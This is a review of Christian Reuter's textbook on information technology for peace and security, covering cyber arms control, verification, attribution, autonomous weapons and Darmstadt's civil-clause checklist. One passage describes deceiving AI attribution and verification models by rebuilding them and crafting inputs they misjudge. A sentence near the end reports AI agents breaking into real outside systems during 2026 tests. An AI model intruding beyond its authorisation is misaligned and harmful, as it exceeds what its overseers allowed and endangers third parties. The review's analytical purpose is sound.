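# "Information Technology for Peace and Security": the textbook edited by Christian Reuter

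## What the book contains and how its two editions differ

*Information Technology for Peace and Security* is an English-language university textbook on the role of computing in war, conflict and peace. It covers topics including military hacking and espionage, arms control, the protection of power grids, propaganda on social media and digital tools for peacebuilding. Christian Reuter, a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, edited it. Springer Vieweg published the 447-page first edition in March 2019. The 532-page second edition (Reuter 2024) came out in paperback on 1 November 2024. Both page counts include front matter.

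Reuter planned the book to fill a gap. Peace and conflict studies and most branches of computer science have established textbooks, but *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024) reports only a few publications on the overlap. A computer science student could learn how attackers flood a server until it fails without considering what it means when one state does this to another. Students of peace research tended to study such conflicts without learning how the technology works. The preface to the first edition of *Information Technology for Peace and Security* (Reuter, 2019) addresses both groups, along with engineers, natural scientists and readers from the humanities and social sciences.

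### The editor and the tradition behind the book

Reuter came to the subject through crisis management. He wrote his first doctorate, at Siegen, on technology that helps organisations work together in crises, and he also holds a doctorate in security policy from Radboud University Nijmegen. He leads the chair of Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), which Darmstadt set up in 2017. The chair is part of the computer science department and is also affiliated with history and social sciences. It had more than 30 members by November 2024, according to Reuter's lecture slides *Cyber War und Cyber Peace* (2024).

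The chair belongs to an older German tradition of technical peace research, which uses natural science and engineering to analyse weapons, limit them and check that the limits hold. It began in response to nuclear weapons. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Pugwash, Canada, to discuss nuclear disarmament. That same year, 18 leading German scientists publicly opposed giving the West German army nuclear arms. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker then founded a working group in Hamburg. More groups followed in the 1980s, and the main ones today are in Darmstadt, Dortmund and Hamburg.

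The book builds on two earlier German textbooks. In 2017 Jürgen Altmann, Ute Bernhardt, Kathryn Nixdorff, Ingo Ruhmann and Dieter Wöhrle published *Naturwissenschaft – Rüstung – Frieden* ("Natural Science – Armament – Peace"), which covers technical peace research as a whole. Altmann, Bernhardt and Ruhmann later contributed to Reuter's book. The other is Reuter's 645-page volume of 2018 on safety-critical human-computer interaction, meaning the design and use of interactive systems and social media in crisis and security management. Reuter conceived the 2019 book as a complement to this volume, and its omissions still reflect that division of topics.

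### The concepts it starts from

The book first distinguishes between negative and positive peace, following the peace researcher Johan Galtung. Negative peace is the absence of war, so a ceasefire that holds is enough. Positive peace also requires the absence of structural violence, meaning social arrangements that keep people from meeting their basic needs. A country without fighting has only negative peace if one ethnic group cannot get into the hospitals. In the 2019 edition, Reuter and three co-authors acknowledge the common criticism that positive peace is too broad, since it can apply to nearly every human problem.

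For war they cite a cruder measure from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year as an armed conflict and 1,000 as a war. An attack that shuts down a country's banks does not count as war on that measure, and they wrote in 2019 that nothing had yet amounted to a cyber war.

The security dilemma explains why states arm even when none wants to fight. Reuter, Aal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Outlook* that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each keeps armed forces, which threaten the others. If one state sets up a military hacking unit, its neighbours can hardly tell whether the unit will defend networks or break into them, so they set up their own.

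The book's main answer is arms control, which means agreements that limit, reduce or ban weapons or their use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapon. Verification means the practical measures the parties use to check on one another, such as sending inspectors to a chemical plant. Arms control and verification are both harder with dual-use technology, which can serve civilian and military ends, or do both good and harm. *Dual-Use Information Technology* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2024) covers the cases of cryptography, intrusion software and artificial intelligence. A company can use intrusion software to test its own defences, and a spy can use it to break into someone else's network.

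The 2019 edition gives two different definitions of "cyber peace". The legal scholar Scott Shackelford defines it as a network of rules and institutions that reduces the risk of conflict, crime and espionage online to the level of other business and security risks. The Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF), a German association, defines it as requiring states to renounce cyber war altogether. A government could meet Shackelford's standard and keep its military hackers, but FIfF's definition rules them out, so it matters which definition an author is using.

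### The eight parts of the 2024 edition

Part I covers the fundamentals. Reuter and colleagues introduce the book and then the field, which they now call peace informatics instead of IT peace research. Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund who has worked on disarmament since 1985, explains technical peace research. He sees a considerable tradition of research on weapons based on physics, chemistry and biology, but a big gap in research on preparations for cyber warfare.

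Part II, on cyber conflicts and war, has no PEASEC authors. Ruhmann and Bernhardt, two computer scientists who helped found FIfF, trace information warfare from the late Cold War onward. Military planners used the term for any means of stopping an adversary from pursuing its goals, including influencing public opinion, attacking computers and physically destroying communication lines. Ruhmann and Bernhardt examine its place in American, Russian, Chinese and German military organisation, and conclude that the major powers now treat it as a permanent form of conflict.

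Dominik Herrmann, who holds a chair in privacy and information security at Bamberg, wrote the chapter on cyber espionage. It briefly introduces IT security, covering the goals of protection (confidentiality, integrity, availability), the common routes of attack, and attack trees, which break an attacker's aim down into the steps that could achieve it. Herrmann argues that states face a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if they all stopped state-sponsored hacking, but cheating is easy, so they go on collecting zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). This leaves the same flaws open in the software that citizens and businesses use. In the last chapter of the part, the philosopher Kai Denker, with Marcel Schäfer and Martin Steinebach of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, explains how the anonymity network Tor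 works. They also ask how far officials portray darknets as a threat on thin evidence.

The book's case for restraint is mainly in Parts III and IV, on cyber peace and cyber arms control. Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist who specialises in arms control, wrote three of their six chapters with Reuter. Thea Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Reuter cover dual-use research. Altmann contributes another chapter, on confidence and security building measures, which are visits and exchanges of information that reduce suspicion between armed forces. Klaus-Peter Saalbach, a political scientist at Osnabrück, writes on attribution, which means tracing an attack to the culprit.

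Part V covers critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power and transport whose failure would seriously harm society. The first chapter is by Jonas Franken and Reuter, the next by the network security researcher Matthias Hollick and the computer engineer Stefan Katzenbeisser, and the one after that by a group of information systems researchers led by Ali Sunyaev in Karlsruhe. Part VI, on artificial intelligence, has two chapters, one by Reinhold and Reuter on cyber weapons and one by Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt on unmanned and autonomous weapons.

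In Part VII, Marc-André Kaufhold, Jasmin Haunschild and Reuter write about harmful content on social media. Konstantin Aal, Volker Wulf and colleagues at Siegen write about political activists in conflict zones. The last chapter in the part, by Lisa Schirch, a peacebuilding scholar at the University of Notre Dame, is on digital peacebuilding. Schirch sorts digital peacebuilding tools by purpose: human security (such as maps that give early warning of violence), social cohesion (online dialogue) and social justice (recording human rights abuses). She also discusses unequal access to technology, threats to privacy and misuse by authoritarian governments. Part VIII contains a report on teaching the Darmstadt course and an outlook, for which Reuter asked the authors to look 5 to 15 years ahead.

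The second edition has 31 authors at 14 universities and research institutes, up from 27 at 12 in the first (PEASEC, 2024). PEASEC members wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 22 chapters, compared with 8 of 19 in 2019, and Reuter is an author of all of them. The contributors are overwhelmingly German. Of the 21 people who signed the outlook, only Schirch gives an address outside Germany.

### From 19 chapters to 22

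The first edition has 19 chapters in seven parts, and the second has 22 in eight. The second keeps 18 of the first's chapters, drops one and adds four. Chapters 1, 3 to 5, 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 kept their numbers and, apart from some changes in wording, their titles. The table lists the other chapters.

| 2024 edition | 2019 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Peace Informatics | 2. IT in Peace, Conflict, and Security Research | Retitled |
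| 6. Darknets and Civil Security | 6. Darknets as Tools for Cyber Warfare | Retitled |
| 8. Dual-Use Information Technology | 8. Dual-Use and Dilemmas for Cybersecurity, Peace and Technology Assessment | Retitled |
| 11. Verification in Cyberspace | 12. Same title | Renumbered |
| 12. Attribution of Cyber Attacks | 13. Same title | Moved from infrastructures to arms control |
| 13. Secure Critical Infrastructures | – | New |
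| 16. Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons | – | New |
| 17. Unmanned Systems | 11. Same title | Moved from arms control to AI |
| 18. Cultural Violence and Peace Interventions in Social Media | 17. Cultural Violence and Peace in Social Media | Retitled, about ten pages longer |
| 19. Political Activism on Social Media in Conflict and War | 18. Social Media and ICT Usage in Conflicts Areas | Retitled |
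| 20. Digital Peacebuilding and PeaceTech | – | New |
| 21. Teaching Peace Informatics | – | New |
| 22. Outlook | 19. The Future of IT in Peace and Security | Retitled |
| – | 16. Safety and Security | Dropped |

All of the four new chapters except Schirch's come from PEASEC. The teaching chapter had already appeared in German as a journal article in 2022. Schirch's chapter probably changes the book's balance most, because the first edition had much more on how computing affects peace than on how peacebuilders can use it.

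Alfred Nordmann and Annette Ripper, of Darmstadt's group for the history and philosophy of science, wrote the dropped chapter. They surveyed how ideas of safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers) developed and converged, and suggested that engineers might be the new "guardians of peace". The second edition still distinguishes the two terms in its chapters on fundamentals and resilient infrastructure, but it lacks the long historical view and the book's most direct treatment of how far technology is absorbing politics.

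According to its announcement, the second edition includes new analyses of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war between Israel and Hamas that began in 2023. These analyses are added to existing themes. Neither war has its own chapter, and the book gives no sustained account of the digital side of either. The activism chapter has case studies on Ukraine and Palestine, but its 2019 version already covered activists in both places. In the teaching chapter, Reuter and colleagues take the invasion as a sign that states increasingly use cyber attacks to prepare for physical ones and to disrupt an opponent. PEASEC also mentions that social media both helps people flee violence and spreads disinformation.

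The updating is also uneven. In the 2024 outlook, Reuter and colleagues still refer to Facebook's "current reaction" to misinformation around the 2016 American election.

### Crisis informatics, chapter format and choice of edition

The book contains very little crisis informatics, the study of computing in emergencies such as floods or terrorist attacks, although "Crises" appears in its subtitle and much of Reuter's earlier research belongs to that field. No chapter or section heading in the second edition uses the term. The closest match is Schirch's section on digital crisis mapping and early warning, which is about violence rather than disasters. The infrastructure chapters touch on extreme weather, but in relation to the power grid rather than rescue services. The 2018 textbook is a better source on crisis informatics.

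Each chapter opens with an abstract and a short list of learning objectives, runs to roughly 20 pages and ends with references, with recommended reading listed separately. All but the teaching and outlook chapters also have exercises at the end. Some questions test recall and others require analysis. In one from the 2019 introduction, students work out the central problems of the field from the chapter summaries and their own knowledge of international relations. Reuter designed each chapter to fill one lecture and its tutorial, for a course of four hours a week over 15 weeks. The chapters also stand alone, so a lecturer can assign only three or four of them.

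The 2024 edition is the one to use for a new course or a first reading. The 2019 edition is worth finding for Nordmann and Ripper's chapter, or to trace how researchers described the field before its name changed. Lecturers reusing an old syllabus will need to check its chapter numbers, because Chapter 12 covers verification in the 2019 edition but attribution in the 2024 edition.

A third edition does not seem to be in preparation. In April 2026, the publication list on PEASEC's website gave the 2024 volume as the current one and mentioned no translation. Some Darmstadt students, who hear the lectures in German, have suggested changing the textbook's language.

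## Testing whether a cyber or autonomous weapon can be controlled

An arms control treaty is more likely to last if each party can find out whether the others are cheating. Whether a weapon can be controlled therefore depends largely on what an inspector could observe. Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter wrote the two chapters that deal with this most directly. They do not set out a single checklist, but together the chapters supply the steps of a test:

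1. Write down the rule, such as a ban, a ceiling or a forbidden use.
2. Choose something observable that would reveal a breach: where the weapon is, how many there are, a measurable property, or who sells it to whom.
3. Ask whether the weapon differs from permitted goods in that respect.
4. Ask which secrets the check would expose, and whether states would put up with that.
5. If no check works, look for a substitute. It could be something else to measure, a rule about conduct instead of possession, or an exchange of information that limits nothing.

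### What inspectors check in nuclear and chemical plants

Reinhold and Reuter (2024) write in *Verification in Cyberspace* that a verification regime needs an agreement, specific rules that the parties accept, and practical measures for checking that the parties follow them. The parties may also name an authority to rule on compliance and agree in advance on the consequences of a breach.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. To check compliance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can seal equipment, install cameras, count the machines in a plant, take samples and measure radiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. An annex to the convention sets out who may take samples, who analyses them and how to report the results. In 2023 the inspectorate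 reported that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned a whole class of weapon since 1975, but it has no provisions for inspection, and an attempt to add some failed in 2001. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) judge its compliance monitoring insufficient.

Existing regimes rely on four kinds of check. Inspectors can locate controlled items by visiting a site or studying satellite photographs, and they can count them. They can also compare a physical property with a threshold. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for instance, capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, which a laboratory can check by testing a sample. States can also license exports and trace where the goods go.

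### Why the four checks fail for malicious software

A cloud provider can split a file across servers in several countries and move the pieces at any time. Even an inspector with access to the right machine might miss the file, because a user can hide encrypted data in what looks like free disk space. The machine itself doesn't move, but a military hacking unit can use the same kind of computers as an insurance company.

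Trade controls face the same difficulty, since the software for attack and defence also looks alike. An inspector who finds intrusion software on a military computer can't conclude that it is meant for attack, because the unit may be testing its own defences. Reinhold and Reuter allow a possible exception for software built by hand only for attack. Stuxnet, which secretly altered the control system of an Iranian enrichment plant to sabotage it, fits that description. But most attackers, including those whom investigators presume to work for states, use off-the-shelf tools.

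A threshold requires a measurable property, such as a missile's range or payload, but states have no agreed scale for the destructive power of malicious software. Some proposed definitions of a cyber weapon depend on the target and the intended damage, so they help only after someone has used the weapon.

Counting fails most completely for cyber and autonomous weapons, though it can work for tanks. In an invented example, two states agree to have no more than 1,000 tanks each, a limit like those in the 1990 treaty that capped heavy weapons in Europe. One state declares 950 tanks at ten bases, and inspectors count 950. To break the limit, that state must obtain at least 51 more tanks, hide them from satellites, and find crews and fuel for them. This takes months, and any step could reveal the violation.

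Now suppose the states agree on a limit of ten copies of one exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. Inspectors count ten copies of the 50-kilobyte file. After they leave, a technician doubles the number 20 times, making about 10.5 million copies (10 × 2²⁰). These take up about 524 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the technician can delete them before the next inspection. The limit would mean little even if the state respected it, because one copy is enough to attack any number of machines.

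Inspection would also harm the owner of an exploit more than the owner of a tank, which is as useful after an inspection as before. Reinhold and Reuter call an exploit for a still-unknown flaw a "one-shot weapon" because using it reveals the flaw. Showing the exploit to a foreign inspector would have much the same effect.

### What inspectors could measure instead

To Reinhold and Reuter, thresholds seem the most adaptable of the four checks, if they apply to how much a state uses its computers and for what purpose, rather than to the software it owns. They point out that people designed cyberspace and can change its rules, unlike those of the sea or the air. Their own proposals are more cautious and focus on what inspectors could measure from outside without altering existing systems, because states would accept this more easily.

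Some of these measurements describe the size of a facility: its power supply and consumption, cooling, network bandwidth, connections to other networks and maintenance staff. Data centres already log most of the technical values, and a sudden rise could indicate a new military capability. In 2013, the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity in part of Shanghai to support its conclusion that a Chinese army unit was attacking American companies.

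Other measurements describe what the facility does. Monitoring equipment at the edge of the network can record the metadata of each connection (sender, recipient, time and amount of data). To protect privacy, it can shorten addresses so that they identify only a network, not a single machine. It can also detect the use of Tor, and compare traffic with public databases of known flaws to spot exploits. To stop the host from editing the logs, the system signs each new entry with a key computed from the earlier ones, so changing one entry invalidates all the later ones.

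The size measurements are the easiest to carry out but the least informative about weapons. A small team with laptops and rented servers can mount a serious attack using very little electricity. Thresholds also go out of date, and Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a 10-kilowatt limit on a facility's power supply. If computing per watt doubled every two years (an illustrative rate), 10 kilowatts would provide eight times as much computing after six years.

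Logging metadata at a declared military site looks technically feasible and would give inspectors much more information. But the unit could attack from somewhere else, and some traffic could bypass the recorder without inspectors knowing, because a signed log shows only that nobody changed the recorded entries.

Exploit detection has a bigger gap, because it cannot detect a flaw that nobody has reported. Inspectors could search stored traffic once the flaw became public, but that might take a long time. Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study that put the average life of such exploits at 6.9 years. They respond that most attackers use well-known flaws, but they base this on Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which is weak evidence of what an army would do in a war.

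Other work by the same researchers is less hopeful. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed experts. According to a press release on the research, BlueSky Education's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves*, the experts saw no chance for verification mechanisms, mainly because of the intrusion required. That seems right for states that distrust each other. The proposed measurements could help two governments that already want to reassure each other, but they would probably not catch a government determined to cheat.

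### Banning attacks and finding the attacker

The press release's alternative is to ban certain actions rather than tools. A UN expert group had moved in this direction in 2015 with voluntary recommendations that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, harm another country's computer emergency teams or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory.

Enforcing a rule of this kind requires establishing who broke it, but not inspecting arsenals. Saalbach (2019), in *Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, divides this task into two steps. Investigators first assign the attack to an attacker or group, and then uncover that attacker's real-world identity.

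Suppose malware shuts down the power grid in three countries. Investigators compare the code and the attackers' habits, and conclude that one group was responsible for all three attacks, but they do not yet know whether the group consists of criminals or army officers. Until they do, no one can say whether a state has broken a treaty, because treaties bind states. A state also needs to know who attacked it before it can lawfully respond with force in self-defence under the UN Charter.

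Saalbach sees significant progress on the first step, but finds that digital evidence often cannot settle the second. He recommends combining it with physical evidence, since every attack runs on real equipment, and filling the gaps with conventional espionage. This may well identify the attacker, but it is less useful for proving a breach to other states, because a government that relied on a spy may be unwilling to reveal its evidence. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023) accordingly treats attribution as a legal and political matter as well as a technical one.

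Some experts have proposed an international attribution body modelled on the IAEA. ICT4Peace's *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* notes the proposal but stresses that nuclear technology, which is industrial by design, differs greatly from information technology. Reinhold (2024), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, instead offers a way for a state to prove that it was not involved in a cyber conflict, and a method for rivals to reduce their stocks of vulnerabilities together. Tamper-proof logs might be better than routine inspection for proving non-involvement, since an innocent state would have a reason to disclose them.

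### Altmann's fallback: information about cyber forces

Jürgen Altmann's chapter proposes a less demanding approach, confidence and security building measures (CSBMs). European states already exchange information about their land and air forces under the Vienna Document of 2011, a politically binding agreement within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). *CSBMs for Cyber Forces?* (Altmann, 2021) examines which of the document's measures would suit military cyber forces.

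| Measure in the Vienna Document | Transfer to cyber forces |
|---|---|
| Data on organisation and personnel | Feasible |
| Policy, doctrine, force planning and budgets | Feasible, and partly covered by voluntary OSCE measures |
| Consultation about unusual activities, voluntary visits | Feasible, and partly covered already |
| Data on weapons | Very intrusive |
| Plans for deployment | Hard to define and carry out |
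| Advance notice of military activities | Very intrusive and hard to define |
| Observation of military activities | Very intrusive |
| Annual calendars, limits on large activities | Hard to define and carry out |
| Inspections | Very intrusive |

The weapons row shows why the transfer is only partial. For conventional equipment, states supply photographs from several angles, which reveal little that an enemy could use. The equivalent for an exploit would be a description of the flaw, which would let the other side repair it. Exercises raise a similar problem, because foreign officers can watch a tank manoeuvre from a distance but would have to see the methods used to follow a cyber exercise.

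The OSCE's existing measures for cyberspace are voluntary and do not cover armed forces. Altmann wants binding measures that include them. A government could still lie about its budget or keep a unit secret, and none of the feasible measures would reduce anyone's arsenal, but neighbours would have less to guess about. If a state knows that a rival's new cyber command has 300 staff and a published doctrine, it has less reason to prepare for one with 5,000. These measures are the easiest to start on of everything the book proposes for cyber forces, because they do not require anyone to inspect software.

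### Why autonomous weapons attract armies and destabilise relations between them

Unlike an exploit, an armed drone has a location, can be counted and has to be shipped to a buyer. Control is still difficult because the drone's most important capabilities may be in its software. *Unmanned Systems* (Schörnig, 2019), a chapter in the textbook's first edition, explains this difficulty using the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A human supervisor may be able to stop the system, but it does not need one to fire.

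The military case for these weapons is substantial. Robots can take over dirty, dull or dangerous work, so fewer soldiers have to risk their lives. Some threats also arrive too fast for people to respond, so the Phalanx guns on American warships have an automatic mode that detects and shoots at incoming missiles. Remote control by satellite adds a delay of at least half a second, and several seconds in practice, which makes it almost useless in contested airspace. An enemy can also jam the link, but an autonomous aircraft could carry on without it. Such an aircraft could also turn much harder than a piloted one, because pilots black out at around 6 to 8 g, while experts expect unmanned jets to manage 20 g or more.

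Schörnig objects that these advantages become dangerous once both sides have them. He considers relations between rivals stable when neither can gain from a surprise attack, each knows roughly what the other has, and both have time in a crisis to check whether an alarm is real. Autonomous weapons take away much of that time. In the 2010 "flash crash", share prices collapsed within minutes, probably because trading algorithms were reacting to one another. Two opposing swarms might similarly escalate a border incident before any commander understood it. A human supervisor helps only up to a point, because people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendations.

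Limits on autonomous weapons are also hard to verify. A state could count its rival's jets, but a software module might turn an existing jet into an unmanned one. A state could also agree not to automate the decision to fire, then install the forbidden update just before a mission and remove it afterwards. With machine learning, even the developers may not fully understand what a system can do, so an outside inspector is unlikely to find out. Inspectors would need deeper access to the software to be more certain, which could expose military secrets.

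This argument about software is stronger than the one about a "flash war" because it follows from how easily anyone can change code, while the flash war is an analogy with financial markets. The analogy still deserves attention, since armies want these weapons partly for their speed. Competition also discourages restraint. In 2010 the US Air Force's chief scientist warned that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding highly autonomous systems without the testing that the United States would demand.

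Many critics instead raise legal or ethical objections, for example that a machine cannot judge whether harm to civilians is proportionate. Supporters reply that a robot feels no fear or rage and can hold its fire even when doing so risks its own destruction. The argument about stability would apply even to robots that obeyed the laws of war perfectly, so this reply does not answer it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes that argument at greater length, and Schörnig draws on it.

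### Artificial intelligence in the weapon and in the inspection

The second edition's new chapter on AI addresses the two problems together. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI can control and deploy cyber weapons, and how cyber weapons can manipulate AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (2024), Reinhold and Reuter argue that combining AI with cyber weapons will make arms control harder, although AI could also help inspectors.

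A trained model is as easy to copy as an exploit, and inspectors have no reliable way to tell a military model from a civilian one or to rate its power. If a model launches a counterattack on its own, its owner may be unable to explain to the other side why it did so. Researchers are working on AI that explains its decisions, but an explanation helps little when the system has to respond faster than anyone can read it. Attribution also becomes less reliable, because an attacker who obtains a defender's model and its training data can rebuild the model, test what it would conclude, and design an attack that the model will attribute to someone else.

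However, AI is good at finding things that are similar but not identical. Attackers usually modify code before reusing it, so a search for an exact match fails, but a trained model could estimate how closely a new sample resembles a known weapon. It could recognise a group's habits in the same way, or look for anomalies in the information that states exchange as CSBMs.

The most original suggestion uses the model's opacity. A state that will not show inspectors a secret file might still feed it into a sealed system that reports only whether the file is a weapon. Both sides could compute a checksum, a long number derived from the system's program, to confirm that nobody had altered the system.

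The checksum would not show that the system's judgments were correct. To train it, the two sides would have to agree on examples of the weapons they want to keep secret. A state that knew the model could also disguise its weapons to pass the test, using the method Reinhold and Reuter describe for misleading attribution. Using AI to sort large amounts of evidence therefore looks more realistic than using it to judge compliance automatically.

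### The forecasts and the position in late 2026

In their outlook, Reuter and colleagues looked 5 to 15 years ahead, so late 2026 is too early to judge most of their predictions. They expected more armed forces to build offensive cyber units and cyber operations to become a normal part of war. They also expected growing pressure on the leading powers to accept binding rules, which might at best lead to treaties and work on verification. They thought attackers would probably stay ahead of efforts to identify them. They expected weapons to become more autonomous, with humans supervising more than steering, but left open whether states would agree to regulate them.

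The UN process on state conduct in cyberspace has so far produced more talks but no binding rules on cyber weapons, and the 2015 norms are still voluntary. A working group open to all UN members began in 2021. Its July 2022 report, adopted by consensus, called on states to make concrete proposals for confidence building, according to the CyberPeace Institute. The group finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor.

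The UN talks on autonomous weapons have been slower still. They started informally in Geneva in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2023 states asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a result. By the end of 2025 it had produced no treaty.

The outlook warns that cyber arms control would become particularly urgent if states automated their operations. That warning became relevant in 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic (September 2026) reported such break-ins by its own models in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents".

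## Assessing civilian technology for military or harmful use

Inspectors struggle with software partly because the same program can serve attack and defence. Researchers face this problem much earlier, often before anyone knows who will use their results. Computer science students at Darmstadt were already worried about it in 1986, when they chose a baby holding an assault rifle as their mascot. Riebe and colleagues recount this in the book's chapter on dual-use, which also covers how to define the term and assess a research project, and how states regulate the finished product.

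### Three definitions and an objection

The oldest definition of dual use contrasts civilian with military use. It suits nuclear technology, because only states could develop it and the worry was that a country with reactors might also build bombs. Life scientists needed a definition that contrasts benefit with harm, because a terrorist group or a laboratory accident can release a virus with no army involved. The World Health Organization uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for work that is intended to bring a clear benefit but could easily be misused to do harm.

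In 2010, the philosopher John Forge proposed a weapons-based test for whether an item is dual-use. The item's main purpose must not be making weapons, but there must be either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that it will end up in an improvised one.

These definitions often give different results. Payroll software that an army also uses is dual-use only in the civilian and military sense. An app that lets a jealous partner read someone's messages is harmful, but it is neither military nor part of a weapon. A hobby drone that can carry a grenade meets all three definitions. Riebe and colleagues criticise Forge's test for leaving out harmful technology that isn't a weapon, and they conclude that meeting any one of the three criteria is enough. This is so broad that most software would probably qualify.

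Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, objects to treating information technology like nuclear or biological technology because it exists to communicate and process information, has countless uses and does no direct harm. Riebe and colleagues reply that it can be a component of a weapon or the weapon itself, and that sabotaging a power grid could kill many people. Both points seem right. A regulator can list the parts of a uranium centrifuge but can't usefully list every program that might help an army, so it makes more sense to assess particular projects than the technology as a whole.

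### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes this assessment difficult. In 1980, David Collingridge described how a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but slow and expensive to change by the time those effects are clear. Suppose a small team is designing a messaging app. In the first month, it can decide in an afternoon whether the server should record who writes to whom. Five years later, the app has 50 million users and a government is demanding those records to find dissidents. The danger is now obvious, but removing the records could take a year because other features depend on them.

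Governance tends to tighten as a technology develops, from training and voluntary guidelines for early-stage researchers to export controls on finished products. Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society, tries to anticipate some of what would otherwise be learned only later. Riebe and colleagues base it on the precautionary principle of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the pessimistic scenario should guide a decision when the outcome is uncertain. Since someone can imagine a bad use for almost any software, applying this principle literally would stop a lot of harmless work.

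According to the textbook, legislators and managers decide most of the big questions, such as whether a product should exist. Developers still choose the model, the data and the design, and they can warn legislators and managers about risks. Working in short cycles gives developers repeated chances to check for misuse, although a product that keeps changing is also harder to assess.

### Darmstadt's eight questions

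The chapter's most detailed example is the civil clause (Zivilklausel) at TU Darmstadt, a commitment to research for peaceful and civilian purposes. The university resolved in 1973 that its research money should come from non-military sources. It adopted the present clause in 2012 and agreed on a procedure for applying it in 2014. According to Riebe and colleagues, many other universities adopted only a declaration.

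In the official English version of TU Darmstadt's civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), research, teaching and studies "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes". The German text, in AStA TU Darmstadt's *Eine Zivilklausel an der TU Darmstadt*, is slightly looser because "exclusively" applies to the peaceful goals, while the work "should" (*sollen*) serve civilian purposes. That leaves room for research with a military purpose and a peaceful goal. The university's guidance for researchers, *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist*, explicitly accepts such cases, for example equipment to protect soldiers on UN missions.

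An invented project shows how the checklist works. A research group wants to write software that finds people in drone pictures after floods and earthquakes. A public fund pays €300,000 of the project's €500,000 cost, and a drone manufacturer that also supplies armies pays the rest.

1. Is it exclusively pure research? No, because it ends in software for a particular drone. A general study of why image recognition fails in fog might count, and the group would then skip to question 5. The guidance has no precise test for where pure research stops.
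2. Does it have peaceful objectives? Rescue is certainly peaceful. But the guidance also requires that there be no danger of anyone using the results to support force against people, and nobody can promise that about software that spots people. The answer is yes for the intended use and no on a strict reading.
3. Does it serve only civilian purposes? Police use of force counts as civilian here. The answer is yes if only fire brigades will get the software, but the manufacturer's army customers make "no" more honest.
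4. If military uses are possible, do they go beyond protection, supply, intelligence and immediate defence? Finding wounded soldiers is protection. Spotting an approaching patrol is probably intelligence, which the guidance limits to identifying threats. Choosing whom to shoot goes beyond all four. The software's output is the same each time: a person's position.
5. Do the design and planned applications favour peaceful goals? The group can train the software on people lying in rubble and leave out uniforms, weapons and tracking. TU Darmstadt gives the example of a rescue robot that nobody can fit with armour. Software offers less protection, because the manufacturer could retrain it on pictures of soldiers.
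6. Is the funder a military body or a defence company? Yes, although this alone doesn't disqualify the project. The answer would be less clear if a civilian division of the company signed the contract.
7. Could the group become dependent on the money? The manufacturer pays 40% of the budget, and the guidance sets no limit. Control of the results matters too. With an exclusive licence, the manufacturer could sell the software to any army and the group would have no say.
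8. Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication? If the contract allows this, TU Darmstadt sees a clear sign that the project has crossed into military use. A two-month delay for a patent application would probably be acceptable, because the guidance distinguishes industrial secrets from research findings.

The contract largely settles questions 6 and 8. Questions 2, 4 and 5 depend on forecasts made by people who want the project to go ahead.

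The group could now renegotiate the contract, add a written statement to the project file, drop the project or turn to the university's Ethics Commission. Under TU Darmstadt's *Ethik-Kommissionssatzung* (2015), the commission's tasks include judging projects against the clause. Its vote is only a recommendation to the university administration. The commission works confidentially and gives the senate an aggregated annual report, so outsiders can hardly tell how often it objects or whether its objections change anything.

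### Criticism of the clause and the debate in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, 76 German universities had made such a commitment. Critics argue that the clauses cost researchers funding and restrict academic freedom. They also doubt that anyone can separate civilian from military research when knowledge flows both ways. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, critics have also argued that the clauses hinder efforts to equip the German armed forces. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU, accepts that sensitive knowledge may spread to the wrong states but questions whether a general ban on cooperation is the right remedy.

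Riebe and colleagues reply that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research, but prompt discussion and limit the influence of defence funding and secrecy agreements. This describes Darmstadt's procedure well, but it is too generous as a general claim about civil clauses. They write a few paragraphs earlier that some universities use such clauses to prohibit military research entirely.

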